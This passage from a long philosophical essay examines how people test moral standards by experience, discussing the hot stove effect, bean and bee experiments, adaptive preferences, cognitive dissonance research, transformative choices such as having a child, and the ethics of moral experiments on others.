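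She could get some idea from her old records, because people like the eight she now refuses did well under the one-year rule. Her successor may not have those records. If he inherits the two-year rule and relaxes it, his failures will rise from 5 to 15, and he will probably tighten it again.

The lender could avoid almost all failures by lending only to one applicant she was sure of, but she would never find out that 49 other loans would have been good. *When knowing right means doing wrong*, an essay on learning morality by trial and error, compares this policy to playing darts blindfolded on a board of unknown shape. A player who wants never to miss should wait until he hears a dart hit the board, then keep aiming at the same spot. He will rarely miss, but he will never learn how big the board is. Two such players who hit different spots could each end up with a perfectly consistent moral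 code that forbids what the other's permits. Hits and misses are more obvious in the game than in life, but the game explains how two careful people could disagree completely without either having met a counterexample.

The asymmetry is weaker when refusing has visible results. The manager who refused to overrule her staff saw a colleague collapse, so she had some evidence that refusing was a mistake. She still did not see how the month would have gone if she had cancelled the double shifts. People never see the result of the option they rejected, but they notice this least when refusing leaves everything as it was.

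### The hot stove effect

Fujikawa's *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect* traces the idea to Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has jumped on a hot stove will never do it again, but will never jump on a cold one either. The cat is right to avoid the hot stove but wrongly generalizes from it to all stoves.

Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, showed that people and organisations that repeat whatever has succeeded become biased against options that at first seem worse than they are, especially risky and novel ones. They offer ordinary learning as an alternative explanation for caution that observers usually attribute to a dislike of risk or a culture that resists change. A village that has kept its customs for generations may love tradition, or it may have tried each alternative and given it up after a bad first year.

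This can happen even when people don't avoid an option altogether. Denrell (2020), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, considers a learner who tries an option twice, then tries it ten more times if the average result is good but only once more if it is bad. Suppose the option's true average value is 0, so that further results add nothing to her total on average. If her first two results average +1, they total 2, and after ten more tries her estimate will average 2/12, or about 0.17. If they average −1, they total −2, and after one more try her estimate will average −2/3, or about −0.67. On average, the further tries correct most of the early overestimate but only a third of the early underestimate.

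When the results follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, her final estimate averages −0.141, and 58.7 per cent of such learners end up with an estimate that is too low. With a standard deviation of 5, the average is −0.705. So these learners, on average, underestimate an option more when its results vary more, which puts unfamiliar ways of living at a disadvantage.

The learner in this example is not prejudiced, and she calculates her averages correctly. She could do better by allowing for how little evidence she has, as a Bayesian learner does. A Bayesian learner starts with a probability for each possibility and updates it in proportion to the evidence. Denrell proves that the beliefs of such learners are correct on average. But if they collect more evidence after a good start than after a bad one, most of them will still end up too pessimistic, and a minority will be too optimistic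 by a larger amount, which balances the average.

People who look more closely after a bad first impression have the opposite bias. A social worker who makes weekly visits to the families she is worried about, and yearly visits to the others, will correct many of her unfair suspicions but few of her mistaken favourable impressions. Her standard for a good home may then have false positives she does not see.

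Denrell mentions that psychologists have used the hot stove effect to explain why people underestimate how trustworthy others are. People who trust strangers too readily soon discover their mistake, but those who trust too little never lend or confide anything, so they don't find out that strangers would have proved more trustworthy than they expected. They might still sincerely say that their view of human nature is based on long experience.

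### Beans and bees

Experiments have produced the same pattern. Fazio, Eiser and Shook (2004), in *Attitude Formation Through Exploration*, had 88 students play a computer game set on a planet where the only food was beans. The beans varied in shape, from round to oblong, and in number of speckles. Some kinds gave the student 10 units of energy and others took away 10, and each turn used up one unit whether the student ate or not. Students saw a bean's effect only if they ate it. After seeing 36 beans three times each, they sorted beans into good and bad. They correctly identified 77 per cent of the bad beans but only 61 per cent of the good ones; guessing would have got half of each right.

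Students learned the bad beans better than the good ones only when they had to choose a bean to find out its effect. The researchers ran a version of the experiment with 208 students and told about half of them the effect of every bean, including the ones they turned down. These students learned both kinds equally well, which they should not have done if bad results were simply more memorable.

The researchers then encouraged some students to take more chances. In one experiment with 137 students, some gained 10 points from a good bean and lost only 2 from a bad one, while others gained 2 from a good bean and lost 10 from a bad one. The students with less to lose accepted 73 per cent of the beans they saw, compared with 63 per cent for the others, and they learned about good and bad beans more equally.

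A simulation supports this explanation. In *Connectionist Simulation of Attitude Learning*, Eiser, Fazio and colleagues trained a small neural network (a program that learns by adjusting the connections between simple units) to sort the same beans. With feedback on every bean, it made no mistakes. With feedback only on the beans it accepted, it still identified nearly all the bad ones but only 70 per cent of the good ones. The network had no fear of bad beans, so fear is not needed to produce the pattern.

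The last bean experiment, with 75 students, is the closest to how people acquire moral standards. Before playing, each student read a note supposedly written by a successful earlier player, and a second player's note confirmed it. Some students read that round beans with few speckles were good, and others read that they were bad. Either claim could be false. Students who wrongly believed the beans were good ate them, lost energy, and by the fourth time were avoiding them as much as students who had read a true warning. Most students who wrongly believed the beans were bad never found out, although a few tried them anyway and discovered the truth. A child whose elders tell her that a certain kind of life is shameful is in much the same position.

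Students also judged unfamiliar beans, and they tended to call a bean bad if it was equally similar to a good kind and a bad kind. Fazio and colleagues found this even in students who had learned the effect of every original bean, so missing feedback did not fully explain it. People may therefore extend their dislikes further than their likes for reasons that more experience of the original cases would not remove.

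People can also avoid a whole class of things because of one feature. In *The limits of learning*, Rich and Gureckis (2018) call a false belief that survives extensive experience a "learning trap". Their participants decided whether to approach cartoon bees, which were dangerous only if they had two particular features, such as two legs and single wings. A participant stung by such a bee might avoid all bees with two legs. She would never be stung again, but she would miss one of the three harmless kinds, the bees with two legs and double wings. Only about a fifth of participants learned the correct rule, while nearly half settled on a rule about a single feature and were typically convinced that they had mastered the task. When participants got feedback on every bee, most learned a rule that used both features.

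Rich and Gureckis tried several interventions that they expected to help, but people still fell into the trap. *The role of attentional processes*, a later study with 324 participants, used an eye tracker to record which features people looked at. Many of them again relied on one feature and missed rewards.

The woman with the loan fund could be in such a trap. Perhaps loans go badly only for applicants who have neither a steady job nor relatives nearby to help in a bad month. If she insists on a steady job, none of her loans will fail, and she will take each success as support for her rule. She will also turn away applicants without steady jobs whose relatives would have helped them repay, and she will never discover these false negatives.

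The players' errors were all about how to get points or energy, so the games do not show how often an ultimate standard has hidden false negatives. But people probably avoid things more completely in life than in the laboratory. The students saw each bean at least three times and lost little by eating a bad one. Someone who thinks a life without children is empty may get only one chance to find out otherwise, and would have to give up a great deal to take it.

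### When the visible results mislead

Even the results people see can mislead them, partly because some effects take a long time to appear. A borrower repays on time, and the fund counts her loan as a success. Ten years later her son cannot find work, because he left school at fifteen to mind the shop she had bought with the money. Experience will reveal this false positive, but perhaps only after the fund has made hundreds of similar loans. Delay also favours standards whose benefits come early, such as a strict parent's rule that quickly quiets the house.

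People also make the choices that matter most only a few times. Suppose one way of choosing a career turns out well 70 per cent of the time and another 50 per cent, and someone tries each three times. The better way has only about a 54 per cent chance of producing more successes. The worse way has about a 17 per cent chance, and otherwise they tie. Few people choose a career six times, and most have even fewer chances to compare ways of raising a child.

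Several things usually change at once, too. If a factory reopens in the same year that the woman adopts her two-year rule, more of her borrowers will be able to repay, and she may credit the rule for the improvement. To separate the two effects, she would have to keep lending to some people under the old rule, which is hard once she believes it is worse. Similarly, a man who gives up drinking, leaves the city and joins a church in the same spring may be much happier by autumn, but he will struggle to tell which of the changes helped.

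An average can also hide differences between people. Suppose 30 of the woman's 55 borrowers under the one-year rule have relatives nearby, and 28 of them do well, while only 12 of the other 25 do. Loans succeed for 93 per cent of the people with relatives nearby and 48 per cent of those without, so the overall figure of 73 per cent describes neither group. If she changes her rule because of the overall figure, she may turn away people who would do very well with a loan. But the smaller the groups she divides her borrowers into, the more likely she is to mistake chance for a real difference.

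### Exploration and its price

The obvious remedy is to try some of what the standard rejects. Suppose the woman keeps her one-year rule but draws lots to choose 5 of the 45 applicants it rejects, and lends to them as well. Since 35 of the 45 would be bad loans, the chance that all five turn out badly is

35/45 × 34/44 × 33/43 × 32/42 × 31/41 ≈ 0.27

and the chance that at least one turns out well is about 73 per cent. On average she will make about one good loan and four bad ones. If she lends to ten instead of five, the chance of at least one success rises to about 94 per cent, but she should expect about eight bad loans. Under the two-year rule, she would be more likely to find a success among five rejects, about 83 per cent, because stricter standards leave more good options among the rejects.

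If one loan succeeds, she learns that her rule probably has false negatives, but not how to change it. She needs more cases to work out what this borrower has in common with others she has refused. If all five loans fail, which will happen more than a quarter of the time, she will feel surer of her rule than before, even though ten of the forty people she turned away would have repaid.

Approving rejected applicants at random to test a lending rule makes sense only if the lender can bear the worst result. Nobody should test a rule against cruelty by committing random cruel acts. If the rejected applicants vary a lot, the lender could start with those who only just fail, such as applicants who have held a job for eleven months when the rule requires a year. This is safer and will find mistakes near the edge of the rule, but it will never show her that judging people by their jobs was wrong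 altogether. Borrowers also bear much of the harm when she fails, so whether she may experiment on them is a further question.

In *On the Decision to Explore New Alternatives*, Teodorescu and Erev found that people explore too little in some situations and too much in others because they respond mainly to what usually happens when they try something new. This would make them give up too soon on options that usually disappoint but occasionally bring a large benefit, and persist too long with options that are usually fun but occasionally ruinous. In *Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults*, Liquin and Gopnik found that preschoolers and young schoolchildren explored more than adults in a task containing a learning trap, and understood the task better as a result. Children may also lose more while learning, but in real life their parents usually bear the consequences, so adults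 have some reason to be more careful.

A person who does not want to retry rejected options can instead be slower to reject them. According to Denrell and March, people who learn slowly, imprecisely or forgetfully are more likely to take up risky and new activities, because one bad result affects them less. But they also stay longer with options that start badly and never improve. A woman who gives every unreliable friend a fifth chance will keep some good friends others would have lost, but she will also lend a lot of money to people who never repay it.

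### Trying part of an option

The fund could lend rejected applicants £100 before deciding whether to risk £1,000. An applicant who repays the small loan gives the fund some evidence that she is reliable, and a default does little harm to either side. People test ways of living in a similar way when they spend a summer on a farm before buying one, or foster a child before adopting.

Trying part of an option may not show how the whole would work. A tailor who needs £1,000 for a sewing machine cannot buy a tenth of one, so a small loan may do him no good even if a large one would have given him a living. A fund that tries him with a small loan may then wrongly conclude that he was a bad choice, and this false negative is more convincing because the fund seems to have tested him. Where commitment is part of what makes something good, no trial can include it. Two people who agree to be faithful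 for a renewable month will not find out what it is like to rely on a promise that has no end date. Trials can also make an option look better than it is, since nearly everyone enjoys the first fortnight on a farm, including people who would not enjoy living there.

### Asking other people

Learning from people who have already tried what one rejects is much less harmful than trying it oneself. *When knowing right means doing wrong* argues that nobody can learn the boundary between right and wrong without sometimes crossing it. This claim is too strong for any single person, who can listen to someone who has already crossed it, but the essay allows for this by adding that others may do wrong on one's behalf. It also points out that these people have to incriminate themselves to warn everyone else.

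The woman could ask a fund in the next town how its loans to unemployed borrowers turned out, or find out what became of the people she refused. This is the closest she can get to the feedback received by the students who learned the effect of every bean. Her evidence would still be incomplete, because refused applicants who found another lender may have been more determined or better connected than those who gave up.

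Other people's reports can also have the same bias they are supposed to correct. Denrell cites work on online reviews, where a few bad reviews of a good product deter customers who would have praised it, so the bad reviews stay at the top. Reports about ways of living probably work similarly. If the first few people in a town to divorce are miserable, others will be slower to divorce, and people there will keep judging divorce by those few cases.

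The false notes in the bean experiment suggest that people should treat advice to avoid something differently from advice to try it. A person who follows bad advice to try something usually finds out that it was bad, but if she follows bad advice to avoid something, she never does, and she may then pass it on with her own endorsement. She therefore has reason to ask people who warn her against something whether they tried it or heard about it from someone else. Testing every warning would be foolish, though, because some are about real dangers, such as poisonous mushrooms.

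Copying could make matters worse if most people have the same bias. Toyokawa and Gaissmaier found, in computer models and an online experiment, that learning from others improved people's decisions even when most of them were biased against risk. But everyone wanted the rewards in their task. Someone whose neighbour is happy without children can see that he chose that life and smiles a lot, but she may doubt that it is worth wanting or would suit her.

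### Different standards side by side

If several groups live by different standards, each will try some of what the others reject. Suppose a second fund opens in the same town. It also accepts 80 per cent of the good loans and 30 per cent of the bad ones, but by a different rule, so its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. It will accept about 8 of the 10 good loans that the first fund refuses, so only about 2 of the original 50 good loans will be refused by both. This is a numerical version of Mill's case for letting people live in different ways. However, together the two funds make about half of the 50 bad loans, whereas the first fund alone made 15.

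The gain depends on the two rules being different. If the second fund's manager learned the work from the first, she will probably turn away the same people, and the town will have nearly as many hidden losses as before. Unlike the two darts players, the managers also have to look at each other's results and be willing to treat them as evidence about their own rules. If the first manager thinks helping unreliable people is wrong however well it turns out, she will count those 8 good loans as mistakes.

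## When living under a standard changes the person who judges it

The two lenders might learn from each other if each worked at the other's fund for a year. The first could discover that helping unreliable people is worthwhile after all. But a year among colleagues who admire that work could also change what she cares about, and her approval might show only that she had got used to the place. A cook who tastes and salts a soup all afternoon has the same problem, because her tongue gets used to salt as the soup gets saltier.

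Even someone who avoids using a standard to judge itself can have this problem. If the manager moves to a firm where overruling staff is routine and stops minding it, she may have learned that it does less harm than she thought, or she may just have become less easily bothered.

### Sour grapes

The philosopher Jon Elster described one way this happens in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The fox has an adaptive preference, formed by adjusting to restricted options. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains that Elster thought people do this unconsciously, because it is painful to want what they can't have. He contrasted it with character planning, which means deliberately training oneself to want less, as a Stoic or a Buddhist might. A violinist who fails an audition and soon finds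 professional musicians shallow resembles the fox. She would be planning her character if she admitted that she would have loved the job and set out to care more about teaching.

Elster criticised utilitarians who judge a society by how far people get what they want. By that measure, the fox loses nothing when somebody fences off the grapes, since he doesn't want them. Elster objected that the fox's preference cannot justify excluding him if the exclusion caused it. People who live under a moral standard can likewise stop wanting what it denies them, which shields the standard from criticism. If a village forbids girls to study, few women a generation later may wish they had studied, and the elders can cite the women's contentment as proof that the rule is good.

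### Contented people in bad conditions

The economist Amartya Sen argued that very poor people often learn to take pleasure in small mercies and to want only what they might get. He cited a survey done near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half of the widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, but fewer than 3 per cent of the widows did. Sen thought the widows had learned to expect less, not that they were healthier.

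In *Women and Human Development* (2000), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes malnourished women in a dry region of Andhra Pradesh who had no reliable clean water. Before a government programme encouraged them to discuss their situation, they did not consider themselves malnourished or their surroundings unhealthy. Afterwards they began to demand better conditions. Nussbaum concludes that governments should ask what people can do and be, such as whether they can live a life of normal length, rather than rely on how satisfied they are.

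A doctor could have checked what both groups believed about their health. A woman who knows she is hungry and still thinks she ought to eat after her husband and sons is a harder case. The philosopher Serene Khader warns against dismissing her view as a symptom of oppression. According to a review of Khader's 2011 book, *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Khader wants to treat oppressed people as agents who choose reasonably among poor options. The woman may expect to depend on her sons in old age, and so have a good reason to feed them first. She might much prefer to be both well fed and secure, but she doesn't have that option.

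Khader is right that poverty does not make people's testimony worthless, and the woman knows far more about her household than a visitor does. Dismissing her testimony is also convenient for anyone with the power to decide whose complaints to hear. But Khader still has to explain what is wrong with some adaptive preferences, and her answer is that they fail to lead to flourishing lives. Most people would agree that hunger prevents flourishing, so this answer works well for the woman who eats last. It does not help much when people disagree about what flourishing is, for example over whether a nun who has given up marriage and property is living well.

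### Telling adaptation from learning

One way to test whether people have learned from experience or are only consoling themselves is to give them the option they lacked. If somebody lowers the vine and the fox eats the grapes greedily, he was only consoling himself when he called them sour. Elster thought that preferences based on learning should be more stable, because people keep what they have learned when their options change. If a woman moves to a farm and learns that she likes country life, she should still like it when she can afford a flat in the city.

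But adaptive preferences can persist. *When Microcredit Doesn't Empower Poor Women* discusses women who still prefer a subordinate position after receiving small loans meant to make them more independent, and attributes this to their need for recognition from others. If a woman's neighbours respect her because she defers to her husband, having her own money doesn't remove her reason to defer. The test can fail the other way too. A man who has learned that he is better off sober may start drinking again when a pub opens next door, but that doesn't show that his view of sobriety was sour grapes.

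Comparing people who have moved in opposite directions would be more informative. Suppose 100 people move from cities to farms and 100 from farms to cities, and five years later a researcher asks them all which life is better. If most in each group prefer the life they have now, they have probably just got used to it. If most prefer the life they left, they may be homesick. But if most in both groups prefer farms, neither habit nor homesickness can explain both results. Mill's competent judges also had to know both lives, but he did not ask which they had lived first. The comparison is still imperfect, because people who choose to move may differ from those who stay, and many changes go in only one direction.

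It also helps to check what the person still notices. The manager at the new firm should be able to say which of the decisions she imposed were mistakes and which upset her staff. If she sees their distress as clearly as before but has found that most of them are later glad of the decisions, she has probably learned something. If she has stopped noticing their distress, her peace of mind is not evidence that overruling them is harmless.

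### Suffering for a group

Psychologists have studied a more specific worry, that people talk themselves into liking whatever they have sacrificed a lot for. According to Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance (1957), people feel uncomfortable when their thoughts or actions are inconsistent, and often relieve the discomfort by changing what they think. A man who has given ten years to a strict religious community would find it painful to conclude that its way of life is worthless, so he may decide that it is admirable.

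Aronson and Mills reported the classic experiment in *The Effect of Severity of Initiation on Liking for a Group* (1959). They invited 63 college women to join a discussion group on the psychology of sex, and randomly assigned 21 to each of three conditions. Women in the severe condition first had to read 12 obscene words and two vivid sexual passages aloud to the experimenter. Those in the mild condition read five milder words, and the rest read nothing. All then listened to a recording that they believed was a live meeting of the group. Aronson and Mills had made it as dull as they could, with speakers who mumbled about the sexual behaviour of animals and contradicted themselves.

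The women rated the discussion and the speakers on 17 scales, for a maximum of 255 points. The average was 195 after the severe initiation, 171 after the mild one and 167 after none. Everyone heard the same recording, so the quality of the discussion cannot explain the higher ratings. The women might have been relieved to pass a frightening test, though, or the passages might have made the subject seem more exciting. Gerard and Mathewson tried to rule out such explanations in *The effects of severity of initiation on liking for a group* (1966). They used electric shocks for the initiation and found the effect again.

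Real initiations provide much less support. *Affiliation During Naturalistic Severe and Mild Initiations* (Lodewijkx and Syroit, 2001) compared newcomers to two Dutch student organisations. One kept about 200 women at a campsite for a week, where they dug ditches, slept little and stood through roll-calls of up to four hours. The other's initiation was much gentler. The severe initiation did not make newcomers like their group more, and in both organisations newcomers in a more depressed mood tended to like their group less. Lodewijkx and Syroit acknowledge that the organisations also differed in size, politics and whether they included men, any of which could have hidden an effect.

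*Does hazing actually increase group solidarity?* followed six sets of recruits through an American fraternity's months-long induction and also found little support for the idea. Aldo Cimino, one of the researchers, says in The Daily Texan's *Study finds hazing may not strengthen group solidarity in fraternities* (2022) that more severe hazing was associated with slightly greater solidarity, but that how much fun the recruits had mattered far more.

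### Choosing and arguing

Researchers have also studied whether people come to prefer things because they chose them. In the usual experiment, which Jack Brehm introduced in 1956, people rank a set of items, choose between two they ranked close together, and then rank the set again. The chosen item usually rises and the rejected one falls. Psychologists took this to show that choosing changes what people like.

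Chen and Risen, in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, argued in 2010 that the same result can appear when nobody's preferences have changed. Suppose 100 people each rank one art print 7th and another 9th. They are in a hurry, so their rankings match their tastes only roughly. In fact, 75 of them like the first print enough to put it four places above the second, and the other 25 would put the second four places above the first. Each person chooses the print she really prefers and then ranks them again, this time accurately. Among the 75, the chosen print goes from two places ahead to four places ahead, a gain of two. Among the 25, it goes from two places behind to four places ahead, a gain of six. The average gain is

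(75 × 2 + 25 × 6) / 100 = 3 places

although nobody has changed her mind. The choice has only revealed which of the first rankings were inaccurate.

Many researchers used a control group that ranked the items twice without choosing, but left out people in the main group who chose the item they had ranked lower. In this example they would keep only the 75, who show a gain of two places for the first print. A similar control group would include everyone, so its average change would be (75 × 2 − 25 × 6) / 100 = 0. The researchers would then attribute the difference to choosing. In Chen and Risen's experiments, the gap between the items widened even when people ranked them twice before choosing.

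Choosing may still affect preferences despite this criticism. In *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, Alós-Ferrer and Shi found a mistake in Chen and Risen's mathematical proof, and point out that the gap also widens in experiments that should not have the flaw, such as ones where people choose blindly. In *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021) combined 43 studies that had corrected for the problem, with 2,191 participants in total. They found an average effect of 0.40 standard deviations, fairly modest but unlikely to be due to chance.

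In a third kind of experiment, people argue for something they oppose. According to the standard version of dissonance theory, they should change their minds more if they feel free to refuse, because they can't blame the experimenter for what they wrote. *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 4,898 students in 39 laboratories. Most laboratories asked students to write arguments for raising their own tuition fees. The researchers reminded some students that they could refuse and simply told others to begin. A third group wrote about other policies.

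Support for the unpopular policy rose by 1.00 point among students who were told they could refuse to write arguments for it and by 0.97 among those who were not, so freedom to refuse made no clear difference. It rose by only 0.47 among students who wrote about something else. Writing the arguments had a small effect, but dissonance may not be the reason, since the students could have found their own arguments persuasive. Students who felt more uncomfortable while writing also ended up less favourable to the policy, the opposite of what dissonance theory predicts. The earlier experiment that Vaidis and colleagues modelled theirs on found a very large effect of free choice, but it had only ten people in each group.

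Critics pointed out that even the students who were told to begin felt moderately free to refuse. Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024), in *When Replication Fails*, reply that some earlier studies reported the effect although their participants had felt even freer. They add that they tested one procedure and have not disproved the whole theory. The preprint *Cults, Conscripts, and College Boys* is more sceptical, arguing from research on military conscription, fraternities and failed prophecies that people do not generally come to approve of what they have suffered for or been forced to do.

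So a person who is miserable throughout a trial of some way of life will probably not talk herself into loving it just because it was hard. Smaller biases remain. She may like it a little more because she chose it, and she may persuade herself with the arguments she gives her doubtful friends. If the fraternity is typical, she may also become attached to a group because its members are fun, even if its standards are bad. None of these experiments lasted longer than a few months, so they don't show what twenty years in a community would do to her judgment.

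### Paul on having a child

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that some choices are hard to make rationally because of how they will change the person who makes them. Her main example is a woman deciding whether to have her first child.

Paul begins with the standard theory of rational choice, in which a person works out how good each possible outcome would be, weights that value by how likely the outcome is, and chooses the option with the highest average. If a concert would be worth 10 to you on a good night and 2 on a bad one, and the two are equally likely, going is worth 6, so it is the rational choice if staying at home is worth 5. People often decide whether to have children in a similar way, by imagining what being a parent would be like and asking whether they would be happier.

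According to Paul, the woman cannot do this, because she can't know what having her own child is like until she has one. Similarly, someone who has spent her life in a black-and-white room could read every book about colour and still not know what it is like to see red. Paul calls experiences of this kind epistemically transformative. The woman's problem is worse than the concert-goer's because she does not know what number to put on life with her child, whereas he knew what a good night and a bad night would be worth to him and was unsure only which he would get.

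Having a child is also likely to change what she cares about, which makes it personally transformative as well. Suppose she now rates a childless life at 7 and life with a child at 4, but as a mother she would rate them at 3 and 9. Even if she could learn these numbers in advance, she would have to decide which pair to use. She will be glad of her choice either way, so her later satisfaction can't show that she chose well. Paul concludes that she cannot choose rationally by asking what each life would be like for her. She can instead ask whether she wants to discover what parenthood is like and who she would become.

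The first part of this argument seems too strong. A patient can decide rationally about an operation she has never had by asking how similar patients felt afterwards, and the woman can ask parents who resemble her. Paul answers that a woman may not be able to predict her own response from averages, but the same is true of the patient. The woman may also have reasons that don't depend on what parenthood feels like, such as being unable to give a child a stable home.

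The change in her preferences is a more serious problem, because it affects the parents she asks as well. If parenthood makes most people glad to be parents, their gladness is weak evidence that having children is better than not having them. The comparison between people who move to farms and people who move to cities has no equivalent here, since nobody can go back to never having had a child. But a mother may love her children and still think that she would have had a better life without them. Her view deserves particular attention because it goes against the preferences that parenthood usually produces, although exhaustion or a bad marriage might explain it.

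### Callard on learning to value music

The American philosopher Agnes Callard replies in *Aspiration* (2018) that people usually acquire new values gradually, through their own efforts. One of her examples is a student who takes a music appreciation class because she wants to come to love classical music. The student often has to make herself pay attention. She could only partly explain what is so good about the music, perhaps by saying that her teacher seems to hear something wonderful in it that she can't.

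Callard calls a reason of this kind proleptic, meaning that it anticipates a better reason that the student can't yet state. An ambitious classmate might take the course for an easy grade. He already knows what he wants, and he would be satisfied if he got the grade without hearing a note. The student, by contrast, would feel she had failed if she got a good grade but music still bored her. She sees her present reason as inadequate and is trying to replace it.

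If Callard is right, a person can rationally pursue something without first knowing how much it will be worth to her. The woman considering parenthood can look after her niece, talk to her friends' children and notice what moves her, and so begin to care about some of the things parents care about before she decides. Paul could object that none of this tells her what it is like to have her own child, but Callard's account requires only a partial grasp that can improve, and looking after a niece seems to provide one. The account also connects the later self to the earlier one. The student who eventually loves music can explain what she was trying to hear in her first term, and her earlier self was working to become that person.

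But people can aspire to bad values too. A boy who admires the older members of a gang might sense that he doesn't yet understand their kind of loyalty, so he copies them, accepts their criticism and tries to overcome his reluctance to hurt people. A few years later he thinks that reluctance was childish. He too has acted on an incomplete grasp of a value and come to approve of the result. If we say that he was moulded and did not learn, because the gang's values are bad, we are relying on our own judgment of those values. Callard explains how someone can reasonably work towards a standard she does not yet fully understand, but not how she can tell whether it is a good one.

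Unlike the boy, the student learns to hear things that other people can check, such as a theme returning in a different key, which anyone who reads music can find in the score. She may also reach conclusions her teacher dislikes, for example that a famous symphony is too long. If the teacher treated every such opinion as proof that she needed more lessons, her eventual agreement would mean little, because the lessons would have continued until she agreed. The gang probably treats the boy's doubts this way.

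These signs are not conclusive. Astrologers learn to draw fine distinctions that other astrologers can check, yet astrology is worthless for predicting the future. Becoming less sensitive is not always a bad sign, since a surgeon has to get over her horror of cutting people. But she still knows what an incision does to a patient, and she gives an anaesthetic because of it. We have good reason to distrust the boy's new standard if he can stay loyal to the gang only by not thinking about the people he hurts. But if he remembers them and no longer cares, he is not overlooking any fact, and Callard's account gives us no further way to show him that he has been moulded.

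## Testing moral standards on other people, and whose experience counts

The boy in the gang found out what its kind of loyalty involves by hurting people. Mill would not have protected this experiment. He thought society could bear the inconvenience of experiments that mainly concern the person making them. But once someone violates "a distinct and assignable obligation" to another person, Mill thought others may condemn the conduct and, if necessary, stop it. A single man may give up his salary to live on a boat, but a father of three who does so and leaves his family's rent unpaid can't defend this as an experiment in living.

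*When experiments in living go awry* asks how people may react when they think someone's experiment has turned out badly, even if it injured nobody else. Mill disliked pressure to conform, but he also allowed people to think very poorly of some ways of living, and a neighbour's contempt can be strong pressure. The essay argues that Mill can hold both views consistently, though only with difficulty.

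Many moral standards concern how to treat other people, so the harm principle rules out many of the trials that could show that these standards are wrong. The woman with the loan fund cannot find out whether her rule is too strict without lending to people who don't meet it, and most of those loans will leave the borrower worse off.

### Telling Alice the truth

In the draft paper *Moral Experiments*, Popper and Hänni (2023) argue that people should run more trials of this kind anyway. In their main example, your friend Alice asks how she looks in an unflattering new dress. You usually lie in these situations because it seems morally better, but this time you tell her the truth. As you predicted, she is a little hurt, thanks you and changes into something else, so you have learned nothing new about Alice. But you also expected to feel that you had done something slightly wrong, and you don't.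 That gives you some reason to doubt your rule about lying.

An experiment in living mostly answers a factual question, such as whether people like you are happier as nurses or as accountants. A moral experiment, in Popper and Hänni's sense, tests whether an action is wrong, and its results are mainly the experimenter's own moral intuitions. They admit that the line between the two is blurred, but think moral experiments usually have greater downsides. If you can learn a lot by telling Alice the truth, there must be a real chance of learning that it was wrong, in which case you will have wronged her.

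Popper and Hänni call this a "local" wrong, meaning that the act is wrong apart from anything people learn from it. If you will die as soon as you give your opinion, and nobody else will learn from what you did, you have no reason to experiment and should treat Alice in the way that seems best.

You could just imagine telling Alice the truth, which would do her no harm. Popper and Hänni answer that people can stop thinking about an imaginary case whenever it becomes uncomfortable, so they are under less pressure to get it right. People can also learn something from a real case that they would have left out of an imaginary one, such as the importance of mercy if they have only ever thought about justice.

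### What a trial is worth

A small calculation shows when the lesson could be worth the harm. Suppose telling Alice the truth does 1 unit of harm and has a 30 per cent chance of revealing a better rule, which would then do 2 units more good than the old one in every later case. The average gain is 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 units per later case, so after *n* later cases the net result is

0.6*n* − 1

On average, the trial loses 0.4 units if there is one later case, but gains 0.2 if there are two and 5 if there are ten. For the same reason, Popper and Hänni think people should accept greater losses early in life to gain moral information. A newly qualified doctor can use what she learns about breaking bad news with hundreds of later patients, whereas a doctor about to retire has little time to use it.

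This calculation assumes that no one learns the wrong lesson from the trial. Suppose you also have a 20 per cent chance of adopting a worse rule because of it, which loses 2 units in every later case. The average gain then falls to 0.2 units per case, and the trial produces a net gain only from the sixth case on. If you are as likely to adopt a worse rule as a better one, it never produces a net gain.

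Popper and Hänni avoid this problem in their own example by stipulating that the trial reveals the truth. A woman thinks it equally likely that animals matter morally and that only humans do. If animals matter, a vegan life is worth 1,000,000 units and a life of eating meat is worth nothing. If only humans matter, the vegan life is still worth 1,000,000 but the other is worth 2,000,000. Choosing by the toss of a coin is worth 1,000,000 on average. For a price of 100 units, she can instead take a class in which she butchers and cooks a chicken and learns which view is right. She will then live accordingly, which is worth

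0.5 × 1,000,000 + 0.5 × 2,000,000 − 100 = 1,499,900

The information is clearly worth more than the class costs, but it is doubtful that the class would provide it. She may be revolted only because she dislikes blood, or calm by the third chicken only because she has got used to killing them. If the class left her with the wrong view as often as the right one, it would not be worth paying for.

They do consider whether moral intuitions share a bias, which would matter because we learn much less from ten experiments with the same flaw than from ten with unrelated flaws. Like Brophy, they would trust intuitions less where there is a known source of bias, so they share his problem of deciding what counts as a source of bias.

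### Who pays

This sum subtracts Alice's hurt from benefits that may go to other people. For example, upsetting Alice might make you a better friend to Bridget. Popper and Hänni recognise the objection that it is wrong to make a victim of one person for the sake of others. They reply that a person who refuses to experiment will go on doing harm herself by following a bad rule. On their view, she is choosing between a smaller harm now and a larger one later, and she is responsible for both.

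This is a good reply to someone who mainly wants to limit the number of wrongs she commits, but a much weaker one to Alice, who can say that she came for advice and did not agree to help improve anyone's record. The sum also doesn't protect her when there are many later cases. A trial that does 1,000 units of harm to one person still has a net benefit from the 1,667th later case on, and a large country could reach that number in an afternoon. If people have rights against being harmed for others' benefit, those rights have to limit which trials anyone may run, however much we would learn from them.

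Popper and Hänni also suggest a gentler method, in which people put themselves in positions where they will face unfamiliar moral problems, such as running a local club, and do what seems best each time. They will learn from their mistakes without ever choosing an act they think is worse. This method is much easier to defend, but it will rarely reveal a standard's false negatives, because nobody does what the standard forbids.

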